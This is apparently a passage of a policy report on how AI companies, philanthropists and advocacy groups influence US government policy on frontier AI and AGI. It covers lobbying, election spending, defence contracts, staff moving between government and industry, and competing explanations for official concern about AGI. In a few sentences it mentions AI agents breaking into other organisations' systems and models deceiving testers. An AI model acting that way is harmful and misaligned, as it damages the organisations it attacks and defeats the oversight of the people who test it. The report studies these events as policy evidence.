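| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI and Google; Meta complained about differing state rules | Steered federal money away from states with "burdensome" rules, but accepted "prudent" state laws |
| Treat training on copyrighted work as fair use | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Did not address it |
| Leave open models unrestricted | Meta | Left the decision to developers and promised a "supportive environment" |
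| Build federal capacity to test models for security risks | Anthropic and Google; OpenAI if participation was voluntary | Recommended it, without a duty on companies |
| Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Did not name the chip |
| Speed up permits for power and data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Recommended it |
| Speed up government use of AI | All four | Recommended it |

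Rivalry with China was the main argument for many of these requests. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could train on anything while American ones lacked fair use, the race for AI would be "effectively over". Meta argued that restrictions on open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standards. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, points out that both companies wanted these policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success gave them a new argument. That argument might still be right, but the companies would have wanted free training data even if AGI were far off.

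In its submission, Anthropic asked for more oversight than the others did. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, and thought testing should be mandatory if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Platformer interprets this as an attempt to interest Trump's officials in safety by presenting it as a national security issue. Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, and predicted that a single training run would need about five gigawatts.

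Google proposed that a company's home government test its most dangerous models and that other countries accept the results instead of running their own tests. This approach, which Google called "test once, run everywhere", would spare developers from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries. But Kenya or Norway would have to trust American tests that Google wanted to keep voluntary, and these might not cover what worried their people most.

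The companies did not get everything they wanted. Congress had just left a ban on state AI rules out of Trump's budget law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, and the Action Plan could not override state laws by itself. At the launch, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, but his advisers had not put this in the plan. His administration restricted sales of the H20 chip in April, as Anthropic had asked, but agreed in July to let them resume. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

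A match between a company's request and a policy is weak evidence of influence when many others wanted the same thing. The Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives, also complained about a patchwork of state laws, according to Just Security. Trump had also made AI dominance national policy before he asked for comments. Better evidence would be an unusual idea that appeared first in a company's letter and later in policy.

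Two requests from OpenAI's Lehane may have influenced government plans. He asked for government purchases, loans and guarantees to help pay for AI infrastructure. Four months later, Rounds's bill for an AGI committee listed purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as possible forms of support. But Lehane presented these as ideas the administration had already proposed, so both men may have taken them from the same source. Congress removed them from the final text. Lehane also wanted the government to pay for models trained on classified data and for the computers to train them. In May 2026, Cameron Stanley told Congress about the Pentagon's plans for computing centres that could train such models. OpenAI may have helped put the idea on the agenda, though the Pentagon has secret data and could easily have thought of it alone.

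### Lobbying and election money

Companies must report their federal lobbying to Congress. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. In 2024 OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. The reports list the subjects of the lobbying but not the amount spent on each, so Meta's total includes spending on other matters, such as children's safety online.

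Much more money has gone into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a super PAC network called Leading the Future with an announced $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums for advertising but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. According to Fortune (2025), the network supports AI-friendly candidates from both parties and opposes politicians it thinks are holding the industry back. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier models.

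A few people have supplied nearly all of the disclosed money. Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, according to NOTUS. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The firm and its founders then provided all $25 million that Leading the Future raised in the first quarter of 2026. The Brockmans gave as individuals, but their combined $25 million was about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

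The network claims to have raised much more than its main committee's filings show. By April, it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while the two totals above add up to about $75 million. The difference may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that campaigns against stricter regulation. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money.

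Leading the Future's main opponent also depends on money from an AI company. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026 and is tied to three super PACs. One of these raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That super PAC passed nearly all of the money to an affiliate and ended June with about $494,000, compared with Leading the Future's $31 million.

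The two sides were closer in campaign spending. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, put spending by the Leading the Future network at $26.3 million and by Public First's at $18.9 million. Citation Needed later put Leading the Future's spending at $37.3 million, across 239 expenditures. These sums could matter a great deal in congressional primaries, where few people vote. They may also affect politicians whom neither network has mentioned, in ways that filings can't measure, because a legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring several million dollars of advertising against her.

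### Contracts, staff and the Anthropic dispute

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered civilian agencies their chatbots for $1. A company earns almost nothing at that price, but thousands of officials get used to its product. In September the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, arranged for every federal agency to use Meta's Llama models. GSA (2025) linked this arrangement to the Action Plan.

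The defence contracts cover advice as well as software. A commentary in Savage Minds quotes wording that calls for frontier companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about coming models, so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". The request is reasonable, because if a company expects its next model to be excellent at breaking into networks, six months' warning would give the armed forces time to repair their own. But the company would be advising the Pentagon about a danger that it might also sell products to counter. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, calls it a conflict of interest for companies to judge the risks of what they make. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by recording each forecast and checking it against what the model turned out to do.

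People also move between governments and AI companies. Joe Larson, a former senior Pentagon official, is now a vice president at OpenAI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined its board in 2024. Tarun Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Michael Kratsios worked at Scale AI between his two periods in Trump's White House. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made senior executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked for an AI company. But officials who hope to work for an AI company later have a reason to avoid decisions it would dislike.

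Jacob Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, while he sat on the commission that proposed a crash programme to build AGI. He had also helped to found the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together investors and members of Congress. The forum co-hosted the event where Trump launched the Action Plan.

These ties did not protect Anthropic in 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally apply to suppliers they think a foreign adversary could exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.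 Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute showed that the Pentagon and Anthropic each had some leverage over the other. The Pentagon relied on Claude enough that Trump allowed up to six months to replace it. But Anthropic could not dictate terms, because a rival was ready to take its place. Seven months later, Amodei signed the White House Accord beside Trump.

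### Donors and advocates outside the companies

Philanthropists who fear AGI provide some of the money behind official interest in it. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to set up CSET, whose researchers have made the best-documented case that China is seeking AGI. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, which later ran the "Day After AGI" exercises. The Future of Life Institute, which supplied two members of the former presidents' AGI panel, received hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum.

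Grants like these probably affect which questions researchers study more than the answers they reach. RAND published both James Fearon's doubts about decisive weapons and warnings about a race, and CSET published both Sam Bresnick's study of the Chinese military's troubles with AI and Hannas's work on AGI. But without the grants, officials might have far fewer papers on AGI to read.

Donors and companies also help pay for government staff. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in federal departments and congressional offices. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the backers of a scientific society's fellowship that put AI specialists in senators' offices. A senator with no expert on her staff may find such a fellow very useful, and the fellow may end up drafting her questions or part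 of a bill.

The donors have some ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Anthropic announced nearly three months after Schmidt's national security commission delivered its final report. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Yet groups that these donors support have asked for compulsory tests and limits on training, which would cost Anthropic money.

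Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of section 1535, the Pentagon's AGI law. According to ARI, the final text combined ideas from a separate section in each chamber's bill. ARI claims a smaller role in section 1533, on the assessment of current models, which it says it helped keep in the legislation when negotiators merged the two bills. It does not say which words it contributed to section 1535, so it is unclear whether it was responsible for provisions such as the assessment of human override. ARI's claim is plausible because an obscure section of a very long bill attracts few lobbyists, though advocacy groups like to claim credit.

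Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is president of ARI, which advocated section 1535. He also helps to lead Public First, to which Anthropic gave $20 million. Anthropic announced the gift in February 2026, two months after Trump signed the defence act, so it cannot have paid for ARI's work on the law.

### The calls to slow down

In 2025 the companies mostly asked Washington to help them develop AI faster. On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and global cooperation. ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that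 Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

The idea reached UN Secretary-General António Guterres within days. On 16 September he said that such warnings from people on the front lines could not be ignored and called for common guardrails, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. A week later Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. Guterres was already concerned, having called for an international AI agency since 2023, but Amodei's essay gave him a fresh reason to press the issue just before world leaders met.

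Companies would especially need governments for the second step, because competitors who agree to delay new products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from jointly holding back supply. A government could permit such an agreement or require the same delay from every company. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals and do little for safety if they carried on. Evaluators raise fewer legal problems, but much would depend on who chose and paid them and whether they could publish their findings.

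Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the proposal, saying that every company has to make sure its own technology is safe. ETV Bharat reported in "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026) that he cited Meta's delay of a model as an example. In his view, a company can hold back a dangerous product without an agreement with its competitors. This approach works for dangers that a company finds in time and is willing to lose money to avoid. Trump dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as "a HOAX". Two weeks later, he and Zuckerberg signed the Accord, in which the companies promised to keep their models from hacking.

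## Whose interests does government concern about AGI serve?

People have tried to explain why officials took up AGI by asking who gains from it. Some critics regard AGI as a marketing idea that draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Others suspect large companies of wanting rules that would hurt smaller competitors, or of using fear of China to win public money and escape regulation. Many scientists reply that governments are responding to evidence. Several of these explanations may be true at once, and a company can profit from a belief that is correct. But they lead to different, testable predictions about who will ask governments for what.

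### AGI as marketing

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, published the fullest version of the marketing explanation in *Artificial Power* by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025). A chapter called *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". A company that claims to be close to AGI can ask investors to pay for ever larger data centres, because the eventual reward will supposedly cover any cost. Nobody has agreed on what would count as AGI, so the company can keep postponing its arrival without being wrong. Politicians who believe the claim may also excuse present harm, as Eric Schmidt did when he set aside the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that AGI offers the best chance of solving climate change.

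On this view, warnings of human extinction also advertise the product, because anything that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. They can persuade ministers of its power much as a sales pitch persuades investors. AI Now also thinks the idea of AGI gives authority to the wrong people. When a hospital considers an AI system for its wards, the nurses may know most about what could go wrong, but they will have little say if everyone believes software engineers are about to transform medicine.

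AI Now cites a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That counts against confident forecasts. But the survey came out in March 2025, before much of the recent progress, and the question was about one route to AGI, not whether anyone would ever build it.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres point to beliefs more than sales as the explanation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the thinking behind the pursuit of AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movement to build AGI centralises power while using talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity"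 to evade accountability.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that philosophers of every kind, not just effective altruists, test moral intuitions with extreme, even repugnant, thought experiments. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the goal of AGI came from, a minister cannot learn from its history whether a particular model can break into a hospital's computers. Their account also explains some founders and donors better than it explains governments, since Norway's prime minister and Beijing's city officials have shown no obvious sign of longtermist beliefs.

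*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction may have increased investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. Companies also talk a good deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and these covered warnings about extinction as much as complaints about bias. A company that valued such warnings as publicity would have had less reason to silence its staff about extinction, although it might still have wanted to control the message.

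### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

If talk of AGI distracts people from AI's immediate harms, those who read about extinction should worry less about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Two other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

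Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
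| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in Britain | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it is in the opposite direction to what the distraction theory predicts. The best support for the theory is the fall of 0.42 in May, but it narrowly missed significance and the larger experiment in June did not replicate it. The headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

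This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people forget another, but it is weaker evidence about governments. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a week on AGI cannot spend the same week on privacy. Participants also read a few headlines once, not years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats it as an open question whether such stories change institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

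Politicians who take up both kinds of danger may be responding to their voters as much as to the companies. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 dangers, ranging from bias to extinction. The voters considered the dangers more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower development.

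Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* finds evidence in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that concern about AGI distracts from present harms. The order mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, but its most forceful measures applied to the most powerful models. This may be partly because the Defense Production Act let Biden demand reports from developers in the name of national defence, while he had no equally convenient statute for privacy. Trump's Action Plan is harder to explain as a result of distraction, because it neglects present harms without mentioning AGI. It recommends removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

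People also disagree about how much attention a speculative danger deserves. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that a large enough danger merits attention even at a low probability. This is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it cannot by itself justify taking money from a problem that is already hurting people, because anyone can imagine a disaster.

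### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules or agencies come to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. A large company can gain from strict rules because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. Suppose a licence requires $20 million of tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the tests, while one with $40 million would spend half. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one. Warnings about AGI would make the licence look responsible.

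Sam Altman seemed to bear this out in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that regulation was essential and suggested licensing the most capable models. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the themes in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at that hearing and five others the subcommittee held over the next 16 months. She found that senators took up three ideas from companies: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies defend American values by building it.

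Senators often repeated the companies' claims without the caveats. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's examples are telling, but she does not count how often each idea came up, and some senators may have held these views already. She also overstates the industry's dominance. She writes that technology companies supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 witnesses, about eight of whom worked for such companies at the time. The figure of ten seems to include Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who both wanted stricter rules. Stuart Russell, another academic who favours strict regulation, made the most extravagant claim in her examples when he valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

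Altman's testimony also fits poorly with the capture explanation, because he asked that new laws not hold back smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers. He may have risked little by saying so. OpenAI's response to California's SB 1047 is better evidence. The bill would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI already had people to run such tests, while a new competitor would have had to hire them, so a company hoping to keep rivals out should have supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes Altman for going from calling regulation essential to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in 15 months, presumably a reference to this bill. AI Now is right that he was inconsistent, but a company pursuing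 this kind of capture would have kept supporting regulation.

Some writers define capture more broadly. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) claims that treating AGI as a security matter lets private companies shape policy to entrench themselves. It cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed, as an example of what AGI hype can justify. On this definition, lax rules can also be a sign of capture, and the voluntary tests in Order 14409 are better evidence of it than any licence. But if capture can explain both strict and lax rules, the explanation is very hard to prove wrong.

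### The race with China as a lobbying argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of an American race with China for global dominance in AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In the same passage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he writes that many of the people promoting this story stand to gain from investment and looser rules. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

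Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist who co-wrote a paper with him on the subject, gives examples. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

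The argument that the US is in an AI race with China can serve causes that have little to do with AGI. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how it is used against antitrust and privacy laws. The argument has a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, partly out of fear of Japan, spent a billion dollars on a computing programme that AI Now says failed to meet its own goals.

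Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country benefits from giving up safety rules only if its lead lasts, the rules would have slowed it down considerably, and the extra speed makes it safer. Abiri disputes all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a government might permanently give up a safety law for an advantage that disappears within about a year. His argument that regulation can speed up innovation is less convincing. Emissions standards may have helped to create electric-car companies, but a test for dangerous abilities may simply delay a release.

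Officials have adopted the argument. According to Lawfare, JD Vance has worried that America could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if it paused for safety. But some of the people who make the argument probably believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.

The companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company's business, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's suspicion about motives. But the government cannot satisfy both, so we cannot predict its policy from the rhetoric alone.

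Some of Trump's officials believe in the AI race but not in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, Trump's AI czar at the time, defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology. Race rhetoric therefore explains officials' enthusiasm for AI better than it explains their concern about AGI.

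"Fiction" may be too strong a word, since China says in its new five-year plan, released in March 2026, that it will explore paths to general AI, though Transformer considers the wording cautious. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans become convinced that it is already racing. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The author discloses this, and her willingness to criticise them makes the article more credible.

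### Concern that follows the evidence

Many officials would say they worry about advanced AI because of what it has done in laboratory tests and in the break-ins of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the scientists who warned them, have no frontier model to sell. Norway, Finland and Barbados, which have no leading laboratory to protect or subsidise, have asked for some of the strongest controls.

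AI companies often have reason to play down evidence that their models may be dangerous. If testers find that a model deceives them, its developer may have to postpone the release, reassure customers and prepare for lawsuits. This motive seems to explain OpenAI's agreements with departing staff and the industry's campaign against SB 1047 better than a plan to spread alarm would.

In 2023 Blumenthal said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, and Leach infers that talk of inevitability had limited what he would consider. Two years later he and Josh Hawley introduced their bill for compulsory tests. He had heard from Bengio and Russell as well as from Altman, and he evidently thought he could regulate the technology even if he could not stop it.

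But official concern has not followed the evidence closely. It declined between the summits in Seoul and New Delhi while models became more capable. The congressional commission's call for a crash programme went further than the evidence about China supported. And some of what governments know comes from the companies, or from researchers whose funders already feared AGI.

Not all companies have played down the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many of their own agents' break-ins, and their leaders have called for slower development. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) is sceptical of these calls. It points out that slowing down would require cooperation with China, the country Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips, and calls Anthropic's position incoherent. The two aims are not strictly contradictory, since the United States restricted technology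 sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. But Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Anthropic wants its competitors to slow down first.

### Is AGI a useful concept for policy?

Most of the evidence that alarms governments concerns particular abilities, such as hacking and deceiving testers, which officials can describe without mentioning AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers would do better without AGI as their guiding aim. The shared word makes people think they agree on a goal when they do not. A definition that looks technical can also contain a choice of values. OpenAI's definition, for instance, refers to "economically valuable work", which leaves out caring for a parent at home.

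Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think the vagueness of AGI leads to bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress towards it. Developers who promise a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for, which the researchers call "generality debt". AGI may have become the field's goal more through money and luck than merit, and few of the people whose lives it would change had any say.

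These objections matter to governments because AGI has become a political goal as well as a technical one, as Hendrix (2025) observes in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. If a legislature pays for "AGI" without defining it, the companies that build and measure the system will largely decide what the public has bought. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators that included Mike Rounds asked committees to define AGI better and to assess its likelihood and risks, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The following year Congress removed the definition of AGI from Rounds's proposal.

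Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals and choosing them with the people affected. A health ministry might ask for software that reads chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, then test it in several hospitals. Gebru and Torres make a similar argument about safety in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They say engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI.

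Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better definition of AGI, such as the five levels that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed, might help. But they think "intelligence" and "generality" suggest so much that people would still project their hopes and fears onto AGI, and use them to ask for power and money. They also concede that disagreement over a concept can be healthy. Legislatures regulate privacy, for example, without having settled what it is, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider vagueness alone a sufficient reason to drop AGI.

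Their argument is mainly about what researchers should aim for, but a government may need to plan for something it does not want anyone to build. Specific rules can also be too narrow. A law that lists hacking and biological weapons would not apply to a model that was dangerous because it could manipulate thousands of voters. A planning body with a broad remit, like the Pentagon's committee, is more likely to notice such a model.

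### Who should be lobbying for what?

The table uses capture in its narrow sense, in which large companies seek costly rules to burden smaller rivals.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where the prediction holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | AI companies publicise future dangers and resist rules on present harms | OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for free use of copyrighted work | OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which dealt with future dangers, and described AGI to the White House mainly as a benefit |
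| Capture | Large companies ask for licences and costly tests, and small ones object | Altman suggested licences in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, fought SB 1047 | Altman asked Congress to spare small companies, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state laws |
| Race rhetoric | Companies cite China when they want money, contracts or lighter rules | OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission | Anthropic cites China but wants more testing, and it has since called for a slower pace and global cooperation |
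| Evidence | Independent scientists and states without frontier laboratories ask for tests and limits, and companies resist or keep quiet | Bengio and Russell asked for a pause, and Norway and Finland for mandatory tests | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, and the American commission lobbied for a race on thin evidence |
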